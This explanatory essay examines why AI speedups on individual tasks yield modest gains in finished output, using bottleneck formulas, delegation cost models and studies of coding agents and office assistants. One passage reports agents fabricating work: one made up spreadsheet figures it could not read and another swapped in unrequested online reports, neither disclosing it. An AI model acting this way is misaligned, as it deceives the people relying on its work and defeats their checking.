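The best-known historical case for this view is a 1990 paper by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. It compares computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to figures from David's paper cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*.

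According to the history website HNN, a single huge steam engine powered a factory's whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the workshops on several floors around it. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how factories then electrified in three steps. They first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor that turned the existing long shafts, then gave each group of machines a smaller motor and a shorter shaft, and finally removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor.

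The motors saved a little energy, but the large gains came from rearranging the factory. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could build on a single storey and place the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one section without stopping the rest of the plant.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the productivity gain from electrifying US factories to the 1920s. For about three decades before then, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electricity already supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919, so slow adoption can't fully explain the delay. Many factories had electric motors but were still laid out for steam.

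However, David and Wright warn against attributing the whole gain to electricity. The price of power fell, and mass immigration from Europe ended. Hourly wages in industry, relative to other prices, rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better.

The comparison is also a poor guide to how long AI will take. Factory owners held back largely because their old plants still worked and replacing them didn't pay. An employer can change an approval rule without replacing a building, so offices could reorganise much faster than factories did.

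### The claim that organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the bottleneck argument to AI's effect on society as a whole. They accept that advanced AI is transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, which they call "technological determinism" and attribute to many heads of AI companies.

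The claim develops an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and stress that this doesn't mean its impact will be small.

The 2026 article sets out a position without testing it. It announces a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose founders list the bottlenecks among the things that need more evidence. They disagree with the opposing view about how much a slow stage holds back everything else and whether AI can speed up the slow stages too, and evidence could settle both points.

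### How much a slow stage holds back

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Demirer and colleagues use it to describe software development. In a simple version with two stages, it is:

Y = (aA^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is the output of the whole process. A is the output of the stage that AI speeds up, and H is the human effort in the stage that follows, such as review. The weight a sets how much the first stage matters. The elasticity s measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, such as extra drafts for missing review. If s is close to zero, the two have to go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

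For example, if the elasticity is 0.25, r is −3. A and H both start at 1, so Y is also 1. The weight a is 0.5, a number invented for the example. If AI doubles A, the sum inside the brackets is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5, or 0.5625. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies A by ten, output rises by 26%. As A grows further, its term shrinks towards zero and the sum towards 0.5, so no increase in A can raise output by more than 26%.

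The result depends heavily on the elasticity, as the table shows for the same invented weights.

| Elasticity s | Output gain if A doubles | Output gain if A rises tenfold | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit |

Depending on the elasticity, a tool that doubles the speed of a task raises output by between 21% and 41%. If the tool makes the task ten times as fast, output could rise by only a quarter, or it could more than triple. The bottleneck argument therefore matters more as agents get better.

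These figures also hold H fixed, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. People who save time on the first stage can spend some of it on the second. If AI doubles A and workers use the time saved to put 25% more effort into review, output rises by 46% instead of 21%. In the expenses example, the manager would use the saved hours to get the hotel bill sooner. The formula gives the gain for an organisation that changes nothing else, and a well-run organisation should gain more.

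### From code to finished software

Software is a good test of the argument because programmers leave a record of each stage. They write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a commit. They submit a batch of commits for review as a pull request. Colleagues merge approved changes into the project, and from time to time someone packages the project as a numbered release that people can install.

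In May 2026, Demirer and colleagues published estimates of how AI tools affect each of these stages, based on their matched comparison of GitHub developers. They give separate figures for autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, and for interactive and autonomous agents. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, it counts only work the agents submitted themselves.

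| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | about +30% |

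The cumulative effect on commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. But the 180% falls to 50% for the number of projects a developer works on and to 30% for releases. There is no figure for the effect of autonomous agents on releases because these agents can't publish releases themselves.

The last column adds up separate estimates. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The researchers did not follow any single group of developers through all three steps, so the totals are less certain than the individual estimates.

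### How well the estimates hold up

Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI to see how much of the effect could come from people adopting tools at busy times. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were briefly more active and then returned to roughly their earlier level. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that a busy period could explain. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%.

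Two other checks support the same conclusion. The estimate for autocomplete is broadly in line with earlier field experiments, which found a gain of about 26%. The effect of Claude Code on its early adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. People who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same, showed no such rise.

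AI also tends to write verbose code, which inflates the number of lines. That could explain some of the drop from lines to commits, but not the drop from commits to releases, because a commit with extra lines still counts as one commit.

The figures for releases are the weakest part of the study. They cover only the small minority of developers who had published at least one release in the 11 weeks before adoption. The effect of interactive agents averages 20% but varies widely between products. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the effect for users of OpenAI's Codex was close to zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the tools or the people who chose them caused this gap.

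Counting releases may also understate the gain. A release that fixes a typing error counts as much as one that adds ten features, so developers who put more into each release would seem to gain less than they did. Releases also take time to prepare, and the effect was still growing during the 30-week study.

The data cover only public projects, which leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. In November 2025, public records identified 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agents and captured 73% of those people's activity with the agents. A company's internal software usually passes through more approvals than a hobby project, so bottlenecks there could be worse. But a company, unlike a lone developer, can also assign more people to review.

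The elasticity of 0.25 in the worked example comes from this study. Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity and the weight (0.75) that best reproduced the shrinking effects of autocomplete. Two adjustable numbers can fit five data points fairly easily, and the researchers describe the model as highly stylised. The fit is reasonable evidence that code and review are hard to substitute for each other, but the exact elasticity could easily be different.

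### Whether anyone used the extra software

Even after a program is published, somebody has to want it, so Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four online stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

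People did not use more new software as a result. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. In the three stores where they could measure it, this total was flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

One plausible reason is that the additional apps are worse, because AI lets people publish projects they would once have abandoned. Another is that they are as good as the others but compete for a fixed amount of attention. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between the two. Either way, ratings and downloads measure value poorly, since an app that saves a small clinic an hour a day might have three users and no ratings.

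### Email, documents and meetings

Office work is harder to follow from start to finish, but one large trial shows which parts of it changed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. The researchers compared how the two groups spent their time over six months.

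Workers with access, many of whom rarely used the tool, spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time the average worker had spent on email. These regular users also grouped their email into blocks, which gave them about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time. Weaker evidence suggests that they finished documents 5% to 25% faster.

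Time in meetings did not change, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Workers also did not write significantly more documents or take on noticeably different work. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the assistant changed the work people could change by themselves, such as answering email, but not the work they had to coordinate with others, such as meetings.

This fits the bottleneck argument well, but coordination had little chance to change during the trial. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the median participant had one close colleague with access. A team can hardly redesign its meetings around a tool that only one or two members have. Workers who had more colleagues with access showed much the same pattern, which suggests that access alone isn't enough, though few teams can have had a licence for every member.

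The trial also can't show what people did with the time they saved. The researchers saw how long people spent in each program but not what they wrote, so four hours of uninterrupted time could have produced a much better plan or very little. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and would have preferred a different result, so the lack of change in meetings is more believable.

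### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, some of the gain might eventually appear in their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for this effect in Denmark by linking surveys about chatbots to official records of earnings and hours. Their survey in late 2024 reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially suited to chatbots, including accounting, law, marketing and software development.

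The researchers compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after its release, the two groups' average earnings and hours differed by no more than 2%. This was true even for daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not changed how many people they employed.

About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces with active AI programmes, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that organisations adjust their tasks well before pay or hours change. Similarly, the owners of electric factories changed the layout before output rose sharply.

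The Danish results don't measure productivity, although they are often taken as evidence that AI has done little for it. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether firms produced more. Employers could have kept the whole gain instead of passing it on as higher pay. The gain was also probably small. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at 3%. If workers had received half of that as higher pay, their earnings would have risen by 1.5%, too small an increase for the later study to rule out.

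The results are therefore equally consistent with bottlenecks having absorbed a large gain and with chatbots having saved little time in the first place. They also come from a time when the tools mostly answered questions and hardly anyone could hand over a whole task.

### Work that creates work for colleagues

Speeding up the first stage can also slow the next one. "Workslop" is a popular name for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to find the errors. Suppose the manager sends the agent's expense summary to the finance director without checking it. The manager saves another hour, but the director has to work out why the travel total is too high, ask for the receipts and return the summary, which might take two hours of the director's more expensive time.

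In the formula, A goes up while H goes down, because some of the effort that used to go into approving good work now goes into repairing bad work. If A doubles and useful review effort falls by a fifth, output falls by about 1%, with the same weights and elasticity as before.

MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) explains why people might do this. The researchers spent three years studying how companies use generative AI, and held interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. They describe a moral hazard, where someone takes a risk whose consequences fall partly on others. Workers can use AI to produce something that looks impressive but contains errors or hides their own lack of understanding. The researchers suggest that employers hold people accountable for such work, and even plant errors to see who catches them.

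That would protect the director, but workers who fear blame are less willing to delegate. An employer therefore has to accept some combination of slower delegation and more repairs, at least until agents make fewer mistakes.

The MIT researchers identify the incentive but don't measure how often people act on it, so it is hard to say how much of AI's benefit workslop cancels out. This loss is also easy to miss in studies of individual workers. If a trial of AI agents included the manager but not the director, it would measure the manager's saved hour but not the director's two lost ones. If the director were in the comparison group, those two hours would make people without AI look slower.

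Colleagues produced poor work before AI, and AI can also improve their work. A director who used to get a muddled summary from a weak writer may now get a clear one.

### What firms and national figures show

If faster tasks lead to more output, executives should notice. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues as consistent with their own results. It found that many firms had adopted generative AI but saw limited effects on employment or revenue per worker. These are executives' impressions rather than measurements, but someone who has just bought an expensive tool has reasons to exaggerate its benefits, so modest answers are more informative than enthusiastic ones.

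A gain can also be real even if it has only a modest effect on a firm's revenue. If every firm in an industry writes its proposals twice as fast, they may all compete harder for the same contracts. Customers would benefit from better or cheaper proposals, but no firm would earn more.

National productivity statistics are a poor test of the bottleneck argument, because AI's expected effect on them is small whether or not the argument is right. In May 2026 about 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for work. If each of them saved 3% of their working time and used all the saved time productively, national output per hour would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. A change of that size is hard to separate from normal economic fluctuations, and even harder to separate from the effects of building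 data centres.

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Humlum and Vestergaard think generative AI may be in a similar phase, the bottom of what economists call a "productivity J-curve", in which firms are paying for training, integration and oversight but have not yet seen the results. This is plausible, but productivity would also be low if the gains were never going to come, and the explanation is convenient for anyone who has promised large ones. The case would be stronger if firms that reorganised early then pulled ahead of those that only bought the tools.

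### Whether agents will take over the later stages too

The strongest objection to the bottleneck argument is that a stage is slow only as long as people have to do it. If agents learn to review code, test it and prepare releases, H will rise along with A. Under the formula, a tenfold increase in A alone raises output by 26%, but if AI also doubles what gets done in the second stage, output rises by about 150%. Small gains today are therefore weak evidence that gains will stay small, because output can rise quickly once the last slow stage speeds up.

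In software, agents have already begun to help with more than writing code. Autocomplete only helps people write it, whereas autonomous agents also submit it for review, and they increased the number of pull requests about twice as much as the number of commits. In the model fitted by Demirer and colleagues, with their estimated weight and elasticity, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by at most about 10%, however much it wrote. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they were probably helping with later stages too. The researchers expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as tools improve.

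Many organisations still supervised their agents closely in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in regular use or in pilots. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. The teams had often limited their agents on purpose, because they valued reliability more than additional capability. These answers date from April to November 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. But the teams were cautious because someone had to be sure the work was right, and a better model won't remove that need until people trust it.

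Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some of the remaining bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI still does badly, but that others come from workflows designed before AI existed. Demirer suggests smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving people from writing code to releasing and maintaining it. AI could also summarise meetings and reduce the paperwork for approvals. These changes require a manager with the authority to change how other people work, but not a better model.

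Customers' time is a harder limit, because even an agent that reviewed, tested and published apps perfectly would not give anyone more time to use them. The gain would then have to come from better software or from making the same software with fewer people, and counting apps would not measure either.

In the expenses example, an agent could already check each charge against the company's rules before the summary reaches the finance director. The two and a half days of waiting would remain if the director still insisted on approving every charge. The director could instead let the agent approve anything under $100 with a matching receipt and review only the rest. A small firm might make that decision in an afternoon, but a large one could need a year of discussions with auditors, who might have good reason to ask for them.

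## When handing over a task saves time

The four explanations for the adoption gap differ first on whether handing a task to an agent saves time. If people are underusing tools that already work, delegation should usually save time. Workers who hold back expect to lose whatever time they gain to instructions, checking and mistakes. A simple model of time saved and spent shows that both views can be right about different tasks, since the same agent can save an hour on a long task and waste several minutes on a short one.

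### The break-even number of steps

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, the study of Perplexity's users, starts from a model in which each task takes a fixed amount of effort, for writing the request and checking the result, plus some effort for every step. The fixed amount is higher with an agent than with an assistant, because the user has to describe and review a whole job. But each step takes less effort, because the user doesn't carry it out.

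If f is the fixed cost, m the cost per step and s the number of steps, then:

cost with an assistant = f₁ + m₁s

cost with an agent = f₂ + m₂s

The two are equal at the break-even number of steps:

s* = (f₂ − f₁) / (m₁ − m₂)

The agent saves time on any task with more steps than the break-even number. Suppose the office manager spends two minutes starting a task with an assistant, plus three minutes per step. With an agent, the manager spends twenty minutes on instructions and checking, plus half a minute per step. The agent requires 18 more fixed minutes but saves 2.5 minutes per step, so the break-even is 18 divided by 2.5, or 7.2 steps. It is therefore faster to use the assistant to find the right category for one taxi ride and the agent to reconcile forty charges.

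In an example invented by the Perplexity researchers, using the assistant takes a fixed 1 unit of effort plus 17 units per step, while using the agent takes a fixed 18 units plus 1 unit per step.

| Steps in the task | Value of the result | Cost with the assistant | Cost with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 21 |
| 10 | 200 | 171 | 28 |

Here the agent breaks even at just over one step, and its advantage grows quickly after that. The model explains why people might sensibly keep using a chatbot for small jobs, but it assumes that the agent always succeeds.

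### Adding the chance of failure

Let H be the time a task takes by hand, D the time to write the instructions and V the time to check the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person notices with probability d and does the task by hand. If the person misses the failure, the error costs L minutes later on, including other people's time. Delegation saves time on average when:

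D + V + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L) < H

This adds terms for instructions and missed errors to the formula Patwardhan and colleagues used for the GDPval tasks. It leaves out the time the agent runs, on the assumption that the person does something else meanwhile, and it leaves out mistakes people make when working by hand.

In this invented example, an agent succeeds 70% of the time. The person catches 90% of its failures and redoes those tasks by hand, while each missed failure wastes 300 minutes. A task that takes 120 minutes by hand needs 10 minutes of instructions and 15 of checking. Delegating it takes an average of 25 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 300), or about 66 minutes, which saves 54. A 20-minute task needs 5 minutes of instructions and 8 of checking. Delegating it takes an average of 13 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 300), or about 27 minutes, which is 7 longer than doing it by hand.

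Solving the inequality for H gives the shortest task worth delegating:

H > (D + V + (1 − p)(1 − d)L) / (1 − (1 − p)d)

When instructions and checking take 13 minutes, handing over a task saves time only if the task would take more than 30 minutes by hand, or more than 47 minutes when they take 25.

The next table shows the average cost in minutes after one change at a time.

| Change | 120-minute task | 20-minute task |
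|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 27.4 |
| Halve the time to write instructions | 61.4 | 24.9 |
| Halve the time to check | 58.9 | 23.4 |
| Halve the failure rate, from 30% to 15% | 45.7 | 20.2 |
| Halve the share of failures missed, from 10% to 5% | 63.7 | 23.2 |
| Halve the cost of a missed error | 61.9 | 22.9 |
| Repair caught failures in half the time it takes to redo the task | 50.2 | 24.7 |

Of these changes, making the agent more reliable helps most with both tasks, because fewer failures mean less work to redo and fewer missed errors. But none of the changes is enough to make the short task worth delegating. Even an agent that never failed would save only 7 minutes on it, unless writing the instructions or checking the work also took less time. The long task would be worth delegating even if the agent succeeded only a third of the time.

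As agents become more reliable, better ways to check their work should come to matter more than better models. If the agent already succeeds 95% of the time, halving its failure rate saves about 3.5 minutes on the long task, while halving the checking time saves 7.5 minutes.

The time saved also depends heavily on how long it takes to deal with a failure. GPT-5 makes professionals 1.12 times as fast on GDPval tasks, assuming they redo every unsatisfactory draft from scratch. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that they would be 3.56 times as fast if fixing a draft took no time.

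Another option is to send a failed task back to the agent. If each new attempt takes as long as the first and is as likely to succeed, repeated attempts cut the long task from 66 minutes to 47. They lengthen the short one from 27 minutes to 30, because retrying until the agent succeeds takes longer on average than the 20 minutes needed to finish by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that repeated attempts would raise GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to 1.39. In practice, an agent that can't read a blurred receipt may fail in the same way every time.

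### How much checking is enough

The example treats checking time and the chance of catching an error as separate numbers, but people who check for longer catch more. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off:

d = 1 − e^(−V/k)

Here k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Catching 90% of errors in 15 minutes implies that k is about 6.5 minutes. The best checking time is then:

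V = k × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = k/(L − H)

If the agent's failure rate, q, is below a threshold, q₀, the manager saves time by not checking its work at all. For the 120-minute task, q₀ is 3.6% and the best checking time is about 14 minutes, close to the 15 in the example.

As the agent's failure rate falls from 30% to 5%, the best amount of time to spend checking its work falls from about 14 minutes to 2, but the share of results with a missed error stays at 3.6%. A better agent makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough to use without checking. The exact result depends on how errors are distributed and assumes people know the agent's failure rate, which they usually don't.

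People who trust an agent too much can lose time overall, even though they seem to save the most. In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, but loses 600 minutes if missed. Someone who thinks the agent is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are discovered. A study that measures time only until the person hands in the work would record just the 12-minute saving.

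Lijo tested this by having a language model check 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the language model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, out of an average of nine, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The prompt set a price for each check and each missed error, so the result supports the theoretical model's logic but shows little about how people behave.

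Lijo reanalyses a trial in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 divided by 0.245). An employer can make this calculation without knowing how anyone checked the work.

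Small differences in checking ability can also lead people to opposite choices. Suppose two colleagues have a 45-minute task, with the same agent and the same 25 minutes of instructions and checking as before. One catches 90% of failures, so delegating comes to 46 minutes, slightly worse than doing the task by hand. The other catches 95%, so delegating comes to 42 minutes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that such sudden switches occur under a wide range of assumptions. In their model, people who are poor at finding errors may choose to delegate without checking, because they gain too little from checking. That choice can be rational for the worker but leave the employer with worse results than before. A single rule for a whole department, such as "delegate all reports", would therefore suit only some of its members.

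### How the Perplexity study estimated time saved

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* provides the best-known estimate of the time that delegation saves outside programming. It compares Perplexity's search assistant, Search, with its agent, Computer, which was released in February 2026. The study used 10,000 pairs of opening requests from 8,357 people who used both products between 27 February and 27 May. The requests in each pair differed by little more than spacing or punctuation. Matching them this way makes the comparison fairer, because people normally give an agent harder tasks than they give a search tool.

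Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. These figures come from the company's logs and are reliable, but they measure how long the products ran, not how much time users saved.

The researchers also estimated that people would take 269 minutes to finish the average task with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, a saving of 87%. They did not observe either figure. For the first, they listed everything the agent did in each session and assigned a number of minutes to each action, based on how long a skilled professional might need:

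| Action by the agent | Minutes assigned to a person |
|---|---|
| Search the web, open a page or read a document | 0, because Search already does this |
| Write a new file | 15 |
| Write and run a piece of code | 15 |
| Edit an existing file | 10 |
| Run a typed command | 5 |
| Click or type in a web application | 0.5 per click |

The 36 minutes are the agent's 26 minutes plus a fixed 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the output.

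This method assumes that a person would follow the same steps as the agent. If the agent writes a file and then corrects it twice, the person's estimated time is 35 minutes, even if the person would have got it right the first time. An agent that makes more mistakes therefore appears to save more time.

The 10-minute figure is also doubtful. The average Computer session contained 5.3 requests, which leaves less than two minutes to write each one and review the response. The researchers allowed the same 10 minutes for programming tasks, which they estimated would take a person almost ten hours. On GDPval, experts spent 27% as long reviewing a result as a professional spent producing it. At that rate, reviewing the average Perplexity task would take 73 minutes, and the saving would be 63%. GDPval's experts were grading the work, which probably takes longer than an ordinary check.

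We also don't know whether the people who used Search went on to do four hours of work. Some may have wanted only an answer, in which case the agent would not have saved them 269 minutes. But the estimate counts all 26 minutes of the agent's running time against the savings, and the person may have used that time for other work.

The researchers checked their estimate of 269 minutes in two ways. They had a language model estimate, from the text of each request, how long a professional with Search would take. The average was 227 minutes, which implies a saving of 84%. The model didn't use the list of actions, so the agreement is some evidence that 269 minutes is the right order of magnitude, but its figure is still a guess about work that nobody timed. The researchers also interviewed 25 active Computer users, whose estimates of the speedup, made from memory, ranged from 5 to more than 300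 times, with a median of about 25.

According to the researchers, the time saving would disappear only if the assigned minutes were seven times too high, or if oversight took 24 times as long as they assumed. But they varied only one assumption at a time. If the assigned minutes were three times too high and oversight also took an hour, the task would take 90 minutes with Search and 86 with Computer.

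They also found that each extra action by the agent widened the estimated gap by 2.39 minutes, in line with the break-even model. Part of this increase comes from the method, because many of the actions automatically add minutes to the person's total. The language model's estimates don't have this problem, and they showed the same pattern.

None of these figures allows for failed work. The researchers judged quality by users' next messages, and found clear signs of dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. The trade publication PPC Land points out that a user who accepts a polished but flawed document counts as satisfied. It also notes that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity, and that they compared only the company's own products. The lead author, Jeremy Yang of Harvard, described the results as "approximate orders of magnitude" in a post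 summarising *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*.

Recorded times show a much smaller saving. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reports that experts who used AI on 220 GDPval tasks took about 23% less time on average than experts working alone, including time spent writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The experts with AI also seem to have produced better work, because a separate AI system matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did that of unaided experts. Another AI model judged these comparisons, so the difference in quality is less certain than the times. The experts may have used AI for only part of each task, so 23% is not a direct estimate of what full delegation saves. But it is a better guide than 87% to how much time professionals currently save, because it is based on recorded times.

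### Agents and people on the same tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded both people and agents doing 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They designed or selected the tasks and hired three freelancers for each, 48 in all. They gave the same tasks to ChatGPT agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent.

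On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 87% in the Perplexity study, because Wang and colleagues timed only the agents' work, not the time a person would spend instructing them or checking the results. Across all the tasks, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's.

Some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent struggled to read the company reports it had been given, so it searched for reports online and used those instead. Another was asked to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In the cost model, this behaviour lowers both the chance of success and the chance of catching a failure.

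The recordings also show why the agent's steps are a poor guide to a person's. People and agents went through broadly the same stages, but the agents wrote programs for almost everything, including design work, while people used spreadsheets, slide editors and other visual tools. Estimating a person's time by counting 15 minutes for each program an agent writes could therefore be far off.

The freelancers could choose to use AI. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who relied on it for the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The slowdown is weak evidence against Perplexity's claims, though PPC Land cites it as independent evidence against them. Only about a quarter of the 48 workflows involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the slowdown was measured in roughly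 three people. Those people also chose to use AI this way, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they may have been less skilled at the task.

Delegating most of a task can save more time than delegating all of it, if a person can quickly do the part the agent fails at. In one case, the agent Manus failed at a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone.

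These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models fail much less often. The time needed to check their work has probably fallen less than the failure rates, so there is probably still a gap between how fast an agent works and how much time it saves a person.

### Tasks people would not otherwise attempt

Time saved is the wrong measure for work that nobody would have done by hand. In the Perplexity researchers' invented example, someone has 87 units of effort to spend on the four tasks in the earlier table. With only the assistant, the best choice is the two-step and three-step tasks, which use all 87 units and are worth 120. If the agent is also available, the same 87 units are enough for all four tasks, which are worth 340. The person saves no time but gets almost three times as much value.

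A developer at Microsoft described using AI to automate some tedious web page updates in an hour. The updates would have taken 80 hours by hand, and writing the automation without AI would have taken about 30. The developer would not have spent that long either way. The developer spent an extra hour and got updates that would otherwise never have been made, so it would be misleading to say that AI saved 79 hours, or even 29. Whether the hour was well spent depends on what the updates were worth.

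In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026). Although the question was about new abilities, 45% of the answers described familiar work done faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach, in about two thirds of cases because the developer lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity, and in the rest because the work had not been worth the effort. A further 12.4% described new kinds of work that AI had created, such as directing agents and writing standards for them.

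The survey shows that widened scope is common among developers who use AI heavily, but it doesn't show how common it is elsewhere. Fewer than 9% of the 4,000 developers invited responded, and 89% of those in the analysis said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit". Microsoft sells AI tools and gives its staff plenty of access to them. The survey also measured what people believe they can do, not the quality of the results.

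Records of finished code give stronger evidence. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, a draft from July 2026, follows 5,346 GitHub developers over 28 months. Programming languages take time to learn, so developers tend to stay with the few they know. The researchers dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code by the first piece of work that named it as a co-author, and compared early adopters with later ones.

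In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The average was below one because it includes months in which people wrote no code. Developers also used 1.2 languages for the first time, about four times the normal rate. The number of languages they used stayed higher for several months.

About two thirds of the increase in languages remained when the researchers removed every piece of work that named Claude as a co-author, so code credited to the agent could explain only part of it. Among equally active developers, those who had previously worked in few languages started using two to three times as many new ones as those who had worked in many. A general rise in activity would not explain that difference.

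However, a decision to start a new project might explain it. Someone who wants to write an app in the language Rust, without knowing Rust, has a good reason to install Claude Code that week, so the tool and the new language would appear together even if the person would have learned Rust anyway. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also claim only that people delivered code in a new language, not that they learned it.

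Outside programming, the evidence is weaker. The Perplexity researchers found that 59% of people's requests to Computer fell outside their main occupation, compared with 50% of their requests to Search. But they inferred each person's occupation from the most common subject of that person's Search requests, which makes Search requests more likely to match it. They also found that 23% of Computer requests involved a work task that never appeared in a sample of the same users' Search requests. Part of that difference also comes from the method, because they counted only Computer requests in which the agent took some action, such as creating a file.

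The cost model needs one change for work that a person would not do by hand. When the person catches a failure, they can drop the task instead of doing it themselves. If B is what a successful result is worth, measured in minutes of the person's time, delegation pays when:

pB > D + V + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

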